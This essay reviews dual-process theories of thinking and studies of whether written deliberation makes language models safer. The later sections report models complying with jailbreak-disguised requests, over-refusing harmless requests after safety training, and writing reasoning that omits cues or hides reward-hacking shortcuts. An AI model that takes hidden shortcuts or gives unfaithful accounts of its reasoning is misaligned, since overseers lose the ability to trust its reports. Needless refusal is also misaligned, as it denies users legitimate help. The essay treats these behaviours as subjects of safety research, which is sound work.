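"Biased" and "normative" are only correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing. A normative response agrees with the accepted rule for the task, usually a rule of logic or probability. Evans and Stanovich say that perhaps the most persistent fallacy about these theories is that Type 1 processing causes all bad thinking and Type 2 processing always gives correct answers. Some theorists had built this idea into their terms, as Seymour Epstein did when he named one of his two systems "rational". Evans and Stanovich object that rationality belongs to a whole person. The brain's face-recognition process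 can be efficient or inefficient, but it makes no sense to call it rational. By the same reasoning, a robot can act recklessly even if its planner searches accurately.

They had other reasons for dropping the "System" names besides the implication that the brain has exactly two systems. "System 1" suggests a single system, but it covers emotional regulation, implicit learning and highly practised habits, which are all autonomous but may have little else in common. Stanovich therefore proposed "the autonomous set of systems". The phrase "dual systems" was also ambiguous. Some writers used it for the strong claim that humans have an evolutionarily old mind and a newer one, while others, including Kahneman, meant little more than two types of processing.

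### Whether the attributes go together

A long list of paired traits encourages readers to assume that a process with one trait from a column has the rest. *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (Keren and Schul, 2009) questions whether two-system theories are coherent and supported by evidence. *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, 2011) summarises the critique: speed and effort vary by degree, the traits do not line up with one another, and the two supposed systems fail a requirement that they be able to operate independently.

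Kruglanski and Gigerenzer criticise theories that describe intuitive judgments as associative, quick, unconscious, effortless, heuristic and error-prone, and deliberate judgments as the opposite in each respect. They point out that six yes-or-no traits can combine in $2^6 = 64$ ways, and that 62 of those combinations would never occur if the traits were perfectly aligned.

They also argue that a single rule can produce both intuitive and deliberate judgments. One such rule is to bet on the option whose name you recognise. People often follow it without thinking, but an investor can adopt it as a policy. Researchers have also used it deliberately to predict the winners of men's matches at Wimbledon, and it did at least as well as the official rankings.

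Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that accuracy depends on how well a rule fits its environment. In their example, a printed dot shaded in its upper part looks hollow because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. If you turn the page upside down, the dot looks like a bump. The same fast, unconscious process works well outdoors but fails on flat paper.

Evans and Stanovich answer that the argument from 64 combinations attacks a straw man. They say that Kruglanski and Gigerenzer name no theorist who claims perfect alignment, and that hardly any theory in psychology could meet such a standard. They agree that intuition and deliberation can both follow rules, since anything a computer can model follows rules in some sense, but argue that this does not show that the same mechanism produces both.

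Their positive evidence includes experiments on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. In three experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983, participants judged whether conclusions followed from premises. They accepted 89 percent of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56 percent of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 71 and 10 percent. On average, believability changed the acceptance rate by 47 percentage points, and validity changed it by 32.

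Evans and Stanovich concede that a single process with two conflicting rules could produce this pattern. They rely instead on later studies in which people had to answer quickly or hold something else in memory. Under these constraints, logical accuracy fell and belief bias grew. If the constraints had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more, and logic and belief should both have had less influence on their answers.

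The dispute sharpened in 2018, when the Yale psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh published a critique of the whole two-type scheme. *The Insidious Number Two* (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2018) restates their argument that nobody has ever shown that consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability correlate with one another, and that there are good reasons to think they don't. Melnikoff and Bargh want psychologists to abandon the two types.

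Pennycook and colleagues (2018), a group that includes Evans, Stanovich and Wim De Neys, reply that the critique attacks assumptions that current theorists have already rejected. On their view, a dual-process theory doesn't need a cluster of aligned traits and could rest on a single dichotomy. Melnikoff and Bargh respond that a theory has to make predictions, and that nobody can derive any from a defining feature that correlates with nothing else. They also quote their opponents' papers, including one from 2017 in which De Neys and a co-author describe Type 1 processing as fast, autonomous, unconscious and free of demands on working memory. These are many of the same traits that the group called unnecessary in its reply.

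The rejoinder is correct about a bare definition but weaker against Evans and Stanovich's detailed theory, which predicts correlations under stated conditions. For example, they report that people of higher cognitive ability suppress belief bias better than others only when the instructions tell them to reason logically. Neither position helps a designer who wants to infer several properties of a process from one. If Melnikoff and Bargh are right, a slow process is no more likely than a fast one to be controllable. Even if Evans and Stanovich are right, the correlation holds for human reasoners in certain tasks, and the designer still has to show that it holds for the machine.

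### The case against exclusivity

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, criticises a different assumption, which he calls exclusivity: when intuition and deliberation favour different answers, intuition cannot produce one of them. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray offers the better chance, 10 percent against 9, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. On the traditional account, intuition responds to the number of red marbles, and only deliberation can consider the ratio.

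Traditional theorists apply exclusivity to problems designed so that a tempting answer conflicts with a rule. They do not claim that fast thinking is always wrong, and they accept that adults know at once that 9 is more than 1.

Theories of moral judgment and of cooperation rest on the same assumption. In Joshua Greene's theory of moral judgment, the fast process prompts people not to kill one person to save five, and the slow process leads them to calculate that one death is better than five. The restraint comes from the fast process, and deliberation overrides it. Some theorists of cooperation hold that people need deliberation to control selfish impulses, while others hold that people are generous by intuition and become more selfish when they deliberate. Neither field gives much support to a designer who calls a component "System 2" to suggest moral restraint.

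The traditional view did have evidence behind it. People who gave the supposedly deliberate answer tended to take longer and to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and time pressure often made that answer less common. But these findings leave open what each person thought of first. Take a well-known problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people feel the pull of 10 cents as the price of the ball. If the ball costs $b$ dollars, then

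$$b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, \qquad \text{so} \quad 2b = 0.10 \quad \text{and} \quad b = 0.05.$$

If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. On the traditional account, people who answer 5 cents first think of 10 cents, then reflect and correct themselves.

Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced a method in 2011 that can test this sequence. Participants first give the answer that comes to mind, usually under a tight deadline, while remembering something unrelated, or both. The problem then appears again, and they can take as long as they like over a final answer. Let $n_{\text{right, right}}$ be the number of people who answer correctly both times, and $n_{\text{wrong, right}}$ the number who correct an initial mistake. The share of successful reasoners who needed no correction is

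$$\frac{n_{\text{right, right}}}{n_{\text{right, right}} + n_{\text{wrong, right}}}.$$

Under exclusivity, this share should be close to zero, apart from lucky guesses. In the studies that De Neys reviews, most people who finish with the correct answer had it at the start, and only a minority corrected a wrong first answer. Studies of moral dilemmas and of sharing money show the same pattern. The result covers only people who end up right, so many others may still give the tempting answer both times.

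Even people who give the tempting answer seem to sense a problem with it. Researchers compare the marble problem with a version in which the large tray holds 11 red marbles, so that the count and the ratio both favour it. People who choose the large tray in both versions tend to be slower and less confident when the count and the ratio conflict. The effect also appears when experimenters limit how much people can deliberate, although a few studies failed to find it.

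Limiting deliberation has a small effect on average. De Neys cites one of the largest studies of reasoning bias, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in which constraints on deliberation lowered accuracy across a wide range of tasks from 62 to 52 percent, though some of the correct answers given under those constraints may have been guesses. In Rand's 2019 meta-analysis, which statistically combined many experiments, limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition raised the rate of generous or cooperative choices by an average of 3.1 percent. This small increase goes against the idea that deliberation makes people kinder.

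A defender of exclusivity can always reply that participants managed to deliberate a little before the deadline. Shorter deadlines and heavier memory tasks usually leave the results unchanged, but dual-process theory does not specify how many seconds pass before deliberation begins. De Neys therefore concedes that experiments cannot strictly falsify exclusivity. He also objects on conceptual grounds that an exclusive theory cannot explain how people know when to start deliberating.

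Engineers can disconnect a robot's slow component, run the fast one alone and compare its actions with those of the full system. This would measure how much the slow component contributes in the tested situations, which psychologists can only estimate indirectly in people.

The two routes to a correct answer may still work differently. An adult knows at once that 3 × 10 is 30, while a child learning multiplication adds 10 three times. De Neys suggests that many correct intuitions began as deliberate answers that practice made automatic, though he admits there is little direct evidence for this. Some researchers think that fast "logical" answers rely on surface features that usually go with valid conclusions, rather than on validity itself. Someone relying on such a feature would do well on typical problems but badly on problems where the feature misleads. So even if a fast process gives the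 right answer in most tests, the tests have to include these misleading problems.

### One kind of thinking or two

In *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, De Neys (2021) argues that no good evidence shows whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, and that the answer would be irrelevant to psychologists anyway. A theory with a single process that runs at low or high effort still has to explain when people stop at their first answer and when they keep thinking.

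In *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, the philosopher Aliya Dewey agrees that the debate is fruitless in its usual form. Properties such as attentional control vary continuously, and data cannot establish how large a difference must be to count as a difference in kind. She proposes asking whether human thought uses one or two types of algorithm, meaning step-by-step procedures for solving a problem.

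Dewey's version of the two-type theory has two requirements. Extra mental resources must become available in an all-or-nothing event after the mind detects a conflict, and the algorithms that run before and after that event must differ in interesting ways, such as in how many resources they use. Critics could refute the theory by showing that the resources increase gradually or that the algorithms are too similar. Dewey places the burden of proof on those who posit two types, because they are adding to an account that both sides accept. She admits that she offers theoretical definitions but no way to measure them, and she suspects that progress may require evidence from the brain.

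Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, approach the question with computational models. They asked 128 people to make 60 choices between two stocks, using ratings from four experts whose past accuracy appeared on the screen. One group received instructions to decide spontaneously and as quickly as possible, and the other to reflect and take their time. The standard for a good choice combined the ratings by the rules of probability. If an expert who is right 80 percent of the time favours stock A, one who is right 70 percent of the time favours stock B, and the others rate the stocks equally, then

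$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63,$$

assuming that the experts err independently and neither stock starts with an advantage.

Forst and Glöckner compared several models of how people choose. In one, the ratings and the options form a network and influence each other until the network settles on one option. The others apply explicit rules step by step, such as following the most accurate expert who distinguishes between the stocks. The network model best described most participants in both groups. The instruction to deliberate did not shift people towards the step-by-step rules, although deliberation improved their choices.

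People therefore seem able to benefit from deliberation without switching to a different kind of process, at least in a task where all the information is in view. The experiment doesn't support the argument that a robot needs two separate modules because the mind has two. There may be good engineering reasons for two modules, such as the slowness of large models.

*The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior*, one response to De Neys's 2023 article, concludes that researchers must test how far any given process has the features of System 1 or System 2. Designers must do the same for any component they call System 1 or System 2.

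### What deliberation does

If people often have the right answer before they deliberate, deliberation must have uses besides correction. In a later paper, *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning*, De Neys distinguishes four functions: response control, response generation, response justification and regulation. His 2023 article helps to explain the first three. Control means holding back a tempting answer. Generation means producing an answer that intuition did not supply. To multiply 220 by 30, for example, you can multiply 22 by 3 to get 66 and then add two zeros. Justification means finding reasons for an answer, which the person may already have reached. Regulation presumably concerns managing the thinking process itself.

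A component can perform one of these functions without the others. In its basic design, VINE's System 2 performs generation but not control once the arm is moving. A reviewer can't tell from the label "deliberative" which function it performs, and a safety argument about hasty movements depends on control.

There is some direct evidence that deliberation helps people justify their correct answers. In *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, Beauvais, Voudouri and colleagues (2024) ran three studies with 300 participants in total, using the bat-and-ball problem, problems about base rates and risky economic choices. Participants answered some problems under time pressure and others at their own pace, then explained each answer with no time limit. In two of the three tasks, they were more likely to give a sound justification for a correct answer after deliberating. Some fast correct answers may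 have been lucky guesses that participants couldn't justify, which may explain part of the difference.

People can also give reasons for wrong answers, as participants in the selection task did. Evans and Stanovich know of no participant who attributed a mistake to an established bias such as belief bias. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning it describes produced the answer.

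When people change an answer after deliberating, analysis may not be the cause. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* proposes that the delay alone can change a person's answer, because the strongest impulse fades while weaker alternatives have time to emerge. A robot's queued command doesn't fade while a second component computes unless an engineer makes it expire, so a pause that helps a person might do nothing for a robot.

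### What a designer can still infer

Evans and Stanovich's distinction between benign and hostile environments is more useful for safety than the contrast between good and bad thinking. They call an environment benign for fast processing when it contains helpful cues that the person has practised using and nobody is exploiting people who rely on those cues. An environment is hostile when such cues are missing or others arrange them for their own advantage, as advertisers and supermarket designers do. Fast processing makes more mistakes in hostile environments. Engineers have independent reasons to expect something similar from a trained network, which may fail on inputs that are unlike its training data or chosen to mislead it.

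The psychology still supports some inferences as hypotheses to test on a particular system:

- Extra time or computation may improve answers. The average gain in people is modest, so the designer should measure the gain for the machine and ask whether it is worth the delay.
- A fast component may be reliable on familiar tasks and fail when cues change. Tests should therefore include misleading cues and deliberate attempts to exploit them.
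- A slow component may produce reasons that an overseer can check. The overseer needs other evidence that those reasons had anything to do with the output.

Other inferences have lost support, or never had much:

- A slow component is also controllable, rule-following and open to inspection. Psychologists dispute whether such traits cluster even in people.
- Only the slow component can find the correct answer. Two-response studies count against this in the very tasks that made the idea popular.
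- The slow component will usually correct the fast one. In people, most correct final answers needed no correction.
- More deliberation makes a system kinder or more restrained. Greene's theory gives the restraint to intuition, and the average effect on cooperation is small and in the wrong direction.
- A machine needs two modules because the mind has two systems. Psychologists have not established that it does, and Evans and Stanovich themselves reject that description.

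## Does written deliberation make language models safer?

Developers train language models to refuse requests for harmful help, and a standard model starts its refusal with the first words of its answer. *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares these quick refusals to System 1 thinking, which it describes as instinctive and unconscious. People can get around these refusals by disguising a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the model to analyze the risks in writing before it answers, and they call this "safety-aware System 2 thinking".

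The argument is more plausible for language models than it was for the robot controller VINE, because a language model's written analysis can change its answer. The label leads readers to expect that the change will be a correction. To check this, a tester has to count both harmful compliance, in which the model helps with a dangerous request, and over-refusal, in which it turns down a harmless one. Counting only harmful compliance would give a perfect score to a useless model that refused everything.

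*System 2 alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the argument to agents that carry out long tasks. It credits Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, with the term "System 2 safety". The essay argues that people would be more dangerous if they did not review the likely consequences of important actions, and that language-model agents will make similar mistakes. Its clearest proposal is to review an agent's plan before the agent acts, possibly using a separate copy of the model. The essay draws no conclusion about whether this would work for very capable systems.

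### Training a model to reason about risk

STAIR starts from an ordinary model that answers directly. In the first stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrites 20,000 example answers as a series of titled reasoning steps followed by a final answer, and the model learns to imitate that format. In the second stage, the model tries out several possible next steps at each point in its reasoning, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It then rates each final answer for helpfulness $H$ and safety $S$, both between −1 and 1, and a formula combines the two ratings:

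$$R = S \cdot H + 2S = S(H + 2).$$

Since $H + 2$ is never less than 1, $R$ always has the same sign as $S$, and any answer rated safe scores higher than any answer rated unsafe. A curt refusal with $S = 1$ and $H = -1$ scores 1. Detailed instructions for a crime, with $S = -1$ and $H = 1$, score −3. The search passes these scores back to the reasoning steps that led to each answer, and training makes the better of two alternative steps more probable. Zhang and colleagues repeat the search and training three times. In an optional last stage, another model scores partly finished reasoning so the system can produce several versions and keep the best.

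The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused. XSTest's harmful requests are easy to recognise. The WildChat requests are highly toxic and come from real conversations, and the last set tests whether the model will endorse stereotypes.

| Version | Writes out reasoning | XSTest | WildChat | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 88.0 | 47.9 | 87.4 |
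| Original model, asked to reason step by step | Yes | 87.0 | 50.2 | 65.3 |
| Self-Rewarding (trains on answers it rated itself) | No | 99.0 | 49.8 | 94.7 |
| SACPO (trains for helpfulness and safety in two steps) | No | 88.5 | 58.5 | 96.8 |
| STAIR after three rounds | Yes | 99.0 | 69.9 | 96.8 |

Asking the original model to reason made little difference on two sets and made it much worse on the third. Written reasoning therefore did not make this model safer until the model was trained to reason about safety. Two methods without written reasoning matched STAIR, one on XSTest and the other on stereotypes. STAIR clearly leads only on WildChat, and it differs from its rivals in its search and step-by-step training as well as its reasoning. Testing the trained model with its reasoning switched off would help separate these causes.

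STAIR improved safety without reducing general usefulness. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, its win rate rose from 25.6 to 38.7 percent, whereas standard fine-tuning on the same dataset cut the rate to 9.2 percent. But the main results include no score for harmless requests that look dangerous, which are the most likely to reveal over-refusal.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) makes a similar diagnosis without using the names System 1 and System 2. It attributes some safety failures to models having to "respond instantly", and also to the usual training method, in which a model must infer the developer's rules from labelled examples without seeing the rules.

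OpenAI's remedy addresses both problems. Its engineers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. They then show it the relevant safety rules along with each request and collect answers whose chains of thought refer to those rules. Next, they remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the collected reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules. Finally, they score the model's outputs with a second model that has access to the rules, and use reinforcement learning to make highly scored outputs more probable.

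OpenAI compared o1, a model trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It reports that o1 both complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, which are the right two things to measure. But the comparison cannot show that thinking produced the gain, because o1 also differs from the other models in its general training and in having learned the text of the rules.

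Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence, having tested their own version of OpenAI's method on open models that already wrote out their reasoning. They scored the models' "goodness" from 0 to 1 on undisguised requests from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. A small model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.56 before the safety training and 0.98 after it. GPT-4o, which answers without a chain of thought, also scored 0.98. On undisguised requests, then, reasoning at length was neither sufficient nor necessary for a model to be safe.

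### When the outcome is settled

If written deliberation works as a check, the outcome should sometimes remain undecided until the model has written some of it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for the point at which the outcome is decided. They studied four open-weight reasoning models, whose internal numbers anyone can download: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests, 2,000 worded to get past safety training and 500 written by experts on threats to national security and public safety. They also used 2,885 harmless requests, most of which resembled harmful ones, and for some analyses they added more to make 6,750. Four separate classifier programs judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

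As a network processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation. Ri and colleagues took this list at the first token of the thinking and trained a simple statistical classifier, or probe, to predict from it whether the final answer would be a refusal. They tested the probe on examples it had not trained on, and measured its success by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Ignoring ties, this is

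$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{refusal}} > s_{\text{compliance}}),$$

where $s_{\text{refusal}}$ is the probe's score for a randomly chosen case that ended in refusal, and $s_{\text{compliance}}$ its score for one that ended in compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The probes scored 0.84 to 0.95, and 0.90 to 0.97 when the test mixed harmful and harmless requests. When the probe had to predict either refusal or compliance for each case, its accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, was 76 to 88 percent. A second probe that saw only the first word of the thinking did little better than chance. The useful signal was therefore in the network's internal numbers, and it appeared sharply as the network finished reading the request.

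Even when a model's answer can be predicted at the first token, the later thinking may still affect it. Many requests are so plainly harmful or harmless that any competent process would reach the predicted answer. Ri and colleagues accept this, and they ran further experiments that interfered with the thinking itself.

In one experiment, Ri and colleagues generated eight chains of thought for each request, cut each chain at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among the eight answers as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share that are refusals. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 after the first fifth of the thinking. An average of 0.2 would result if each opening led to one outcome in about 95 percent of its answers, or if one opening in five left the outcome completely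 open and the rest settled it. They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth.

They also examined passages that look like deliberation. Three large language models labelled each sentence in the chains of thought as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. A swing was a change between refusal and compliance, and only 15 to 34 percent of the chains contained one. For each swing, the researchers sampled 100 final answers from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. Between 71 and 92 percent of the swings, depending on the model, made no statistically significant difference to the answers. About 74 percent occurred when at least 95 of the 100 answers already agreed, so the text read like someone weighing a decision that was already settled.

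The exact shares depend on the labels, and all three labelling models agreed on only 64 percent of the sentences. A mislabelled sentence can create a swing where the reasoning did not change direction, which would inflate the share of swings without effect. Swings that had a significant effect almost always moved the answers in the direction the text implied. Real deliberation seems rare in these models, but it does occur.

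Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that the chain of thought plays a larger role. They took 1,946 requests, both clearly harmful and borderline, and had each of four open models write five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain. In all four models, answers to the same request varied less in whether they refused when they followed the same chain than when they followed different ones, so refusal depended partly on the chain.

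Yamaguchi and colleagues then selected the 32 requests per model for which the chain of thought made the greatest difference, and regenerated the rest of the text after each sentence. In a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused or complied. For one request about identity theft, the model refused every time its reasoning opened by reporting that someone was asking how to do it, but nearly always complied when the opening took up the question as the model's own. The two sentences had almost the same content, so the different outcomes don't look like the result of weighing risks. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained by deliberative alignment, settled on refusal or compliance more gradually as it reasoned.

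The two studies are compatible. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, most of which had a fairly predictable outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined the few that could go either way, where a working check would be most valuable. Even when the outcome is fixed within the first fifth of the thinking, it may have depended on what that part contained.

The pattern resembles the two-response experiments on people, where most participants who ended with the right answer had it from the start. Ri and colleagues describe much of the models' later thinking as after-the-fact rationalization, and psychologists also count justification among the functions of deliberation. The resemblance is not evidence of a shared mechanism, because the human result came from reasoning puzzles and the model result came from refusals.

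### Thinking on and thinking off

The most direct test is to run the same model with its thinking enabled and disabled. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request in each mode and compared the majority outcomes. Depending on the model and the type of request, 70 to 97 percent of the outcomes stayed the same. Where they changed, three of the models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often. No model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Forcing the models to continue thinking past their natural stopping point changed little.

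Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared the two modes in ten open models. Without attacks, the slow mode tended to be less safe than the fast one on four sets of harmful requests. But they counted a response as unsafe if either the thinking or the answer contained harmful material, so a model that wrote out dangerous details in its thinking and then refused would fail. This rule makes sense for a product that shows its thinking to users, but it exaggerates the disadvantage of slow thinking for a product that hides it.

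The results in favour of deliberation come mainly from models trained to deliberate about safety, such as o1 and STAIR. So Ri and colleagues also tested nine methods meant to improve reasoning about safety, including STAIR, on all four of their models. None of the 36 combinations reduced both compliance with the harmful requests and refusal of the harmless ones. With Qwen3-8B, STAIR cut compliance from 86.9 to 53.8 percent but raised refusals from 6.0 to 45.3 percent. The compliance rates are high because the researchers chose difficult requests. Without STAIR, the same model complied with 11.9 percent of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set. With Phi-4-Reasoning, STAIR barely changed either rate.

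Another of the nine methods inserts a five-word safety reminder at the start of the thinking. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, the reminder raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.2 to 49.1 percent and cut the number of swings per chain by 61 percent. The model became more cautious, but its text showed less weighing of the case.

These results count against STAIR's most general claim but don't contradict its published scores, which come from other models and other requests. The main experiments used models with at most 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems have. The results also cover only whether a model refuses a request or complies with it, so they don't measure other failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

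### Whether the written reasons report the cause

Even if written reasoning seldom changes a model's answer, an overseer might still value it as a record of how the model reached that answer. Researchers test whether the record is accurate by adding a cue to a question, such as a hint that favours one option. They select the cases in which the cue changed the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

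Other tests of the same model produced different rates. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reported 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 percent for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Lie to Me* (2026) reported an average of 67 percent for DeepSeek-R1 over five types of hint, ranging from 31 to 88 percent. Across the models in that study, chains of thought were least likely to mention pressure to stay consistent. These results vary too much for any single figure to serve as a model's rate of honest reporting, and a rate measured on multiple-choice questions may not hold for decisions about safety.

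Training can also make the text less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. So the penalty reduced mentions of shortcuts more than their use. Google cites this episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

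STAIR and deliberative alignment avoid the most direct version of this mistake in their later stages. STAIR scores a reasoning step by the final answers it leads to. According to *System 2 alignment*, OpenAI's reinforcement learning scores only the final response. But both methods begin by training the model to imitate suitable-looking reasoning. When the model later writes that a request breaks a rule, that sentence partly reflects a style it was trained to imitate, and may not have influenced the answer.

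A separate copy of the model can judge a proposed action directly, so its review depends less on the accuracy of the first copy's account. *System 2 alignment* makes this point in favour of review, but two copies of one model may well miss the same problems.

### "System 1 machines" as a forecast of ability

The opposite label can also mislead. In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) write that language models can be considered "System 1 machines by design" because they rely on statistical associations and have no separate component that manipulates symbols by rules and could help regulate bias.

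Abramski and colleagues compared networks of related words. They built one kind from free associations, to stand for System 1, and two kinds from definitions and categories, to stand for System 2. Gender stereotypes were weaker in people's System 2 networks but followed no consistent pattern in those of two small language models. This is evidence about how those two models organise words. The researchers note that newer models have improved at logical reasoning without a symbolic component, and treat the limits of associative systems as an open question.

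As a forecast, the label implies that language models will fail at long chains of exact reasoning. Mathematical results from 2026 refute that forecast. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with $n$ variables, in time $2^{o(n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The same month, Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm was found by an internal version of its language model Claude without human input. According to the mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026), Anthropic posted a counterexample in December, also found by an internal model, that settles the invariant subspace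 problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

A proof checker spares mathematicians from having to trust a language model's reasoning, but it can confirm an argument only after somebody or something has found it. This gives some support to a defender of the label, who could argue that checkers are exactly the kind of symbolic machinery that language models lack. LeCun's use of "System 1" is harder to refute with proofs, because he asks whether a system predicts the effects of its actions, as his planner does, and a proof does not test that.

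Success in mathematics is little evidence about refusals, where no program can certify the right answer. Ri and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies of reasoning problems, in which a probe could often predict the final answer from the first tokens on easy questions but did much worse on hard ones. Written deliberation probably helps most when the network cannot produce the answer at once. A model that can work through a difficult proof may still treat a borderline request as an easy question and settle it in a sentence.

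### What the methods guarantee

In STAIR, Zhang and colleagues prove which scoring formulas meet two of their requirements. The formula they chose also meets the third, that answers rated safe always outrank those rated unsafe. The ratings come from the model under training, so if it rates a harmful answer as safe, the formula will promote that answer.

A reader can sometimes derive a rough statistical bound from benchmark results such as these refusal rates. STAIR's XSTest rates are all multiples of half a percent, which is consistent with 200 requests. A rate of 99.0 percent would then mean two failures, and we could say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. This assumes that the 200 requests are a random sample of those the model will receive. Test designers usually pick requests for variety or difficulty, so the bound may not hold for actual users'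 requests.

A failure rate per answer also understates the risk when people can ask again. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained small models on the safety reasoning of larger ones and sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many requests that drew an unsafe answer on one attempt drew safe answers on most of the others. The unsafe answers often still contained safety reasoning, and by the researchers' measurements they stayed closer to the behaviour of the model before training. If each answer to a request is unsafe with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in $k$ attempts is

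$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

At a hypothetical rate of 5 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one occurrence in ten attempts is about 40 percent. Pathmanathan and Huang use the variation between answers by generating several and keeping the one whose internal representation is least like the original model's. This improved safety on their tests but somewhat reduced general ability.

The effect of safety training on one model is also a poor guide to its effect on another. Ri and colleagues tested STAR-1, a method that trains models on 1,000 examples of reasoning from safety rules. It reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests by more than half, but raised GPT-OSS-20B's from 26.5 to 71.7 percent. The new examples may have disrupted the safety training that GPT-OSS-20B had already received.

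OpenAI's explanation that o1 is safer because it reasons about the rules is plausible. OpenAI intended the model to work this way, and its benchmark results are good, but the published comparison does not test the explanation. OpenAI could test it by comparing the trained model with and without its chain of thought, on requests sampled from ordinary use, and publishing the number of trials and both error rates.

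## Deciding when the slow system should step in

A reasoning model with thinking enabled writes a chain of thought for every request, so its developers need no rule for when deliberation should begin. But people cannot think hard about everything, and many robots have to act before a large model could finish. Both need a switch, meaning whatever determines when a slow process should take over from a fast one. The argument that a robot's System 2 will catch its hasty mistakes depends on the switch as much as on System 2, because System 2 cannot correct an error unless something starts it in time.

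### A circular explanation

In the traditional psychological account, System 1 answers by default, while System 2 monitors the answers and intervenes when one conflicts with careful reasoning. De Neys argues that this account becomes circular if we also assume exclusivity, the idea that only deliberation can reach certain answers. In the marble problem, a person who is about to choose the large tray has to notice that the ratios favour the small one. If only System 2 can work out the ratios, it must do so before the person can notice the conflict that is supposed to start it.

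Outside feedback can avoid this circularity by triggering the slow system. Someone who hears that a new colleague is named Sue may assume Sue is a woman, and start to think about it only when an office-mate mentions that Sue is a man. This kind of switch is easy to explain, but it works only if the feedback arrives, and a robot carrying boiling water may get none until it has an accident.

Theorists have proposed several ways the mind might switch from System 1 to System 2. Kahneman, and De Neys in 2008, suggested that System 2 is always running at low effort and checking System 1's answers. De Neys now thinks this leaves the switch unexplained. If low-effort checking can produce the right answer, that answer never required hard deliberation. If it can't, System 2 has nothing to compare the intuition with.

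This dilemma is weaker when an answer is easier to check than to find. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone who thinks of 10 cents can add up the two prices and see that the total is wrong, without knowing the right answer. A monitor that takes little effort is therefore possible for some problems, but a theory that relies on one has to explain why so many people get such an easily checked problem wrong.

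Jonathan Evans and Olivier Houdé proposed a third system that automatically compares the outputs of the other two. It would still need System 2's answer, so something would have to start System 2 first. Seymour Epstein and Steven Sloman avoided the need to switch from one system to the other by having both run from the beginning. De Neys objects that this wastes effort on the problems that intuition gets right. The person must also either wait for the slow answer, which loses the advantage of speed, or act before knowing whether the two answers conflict.

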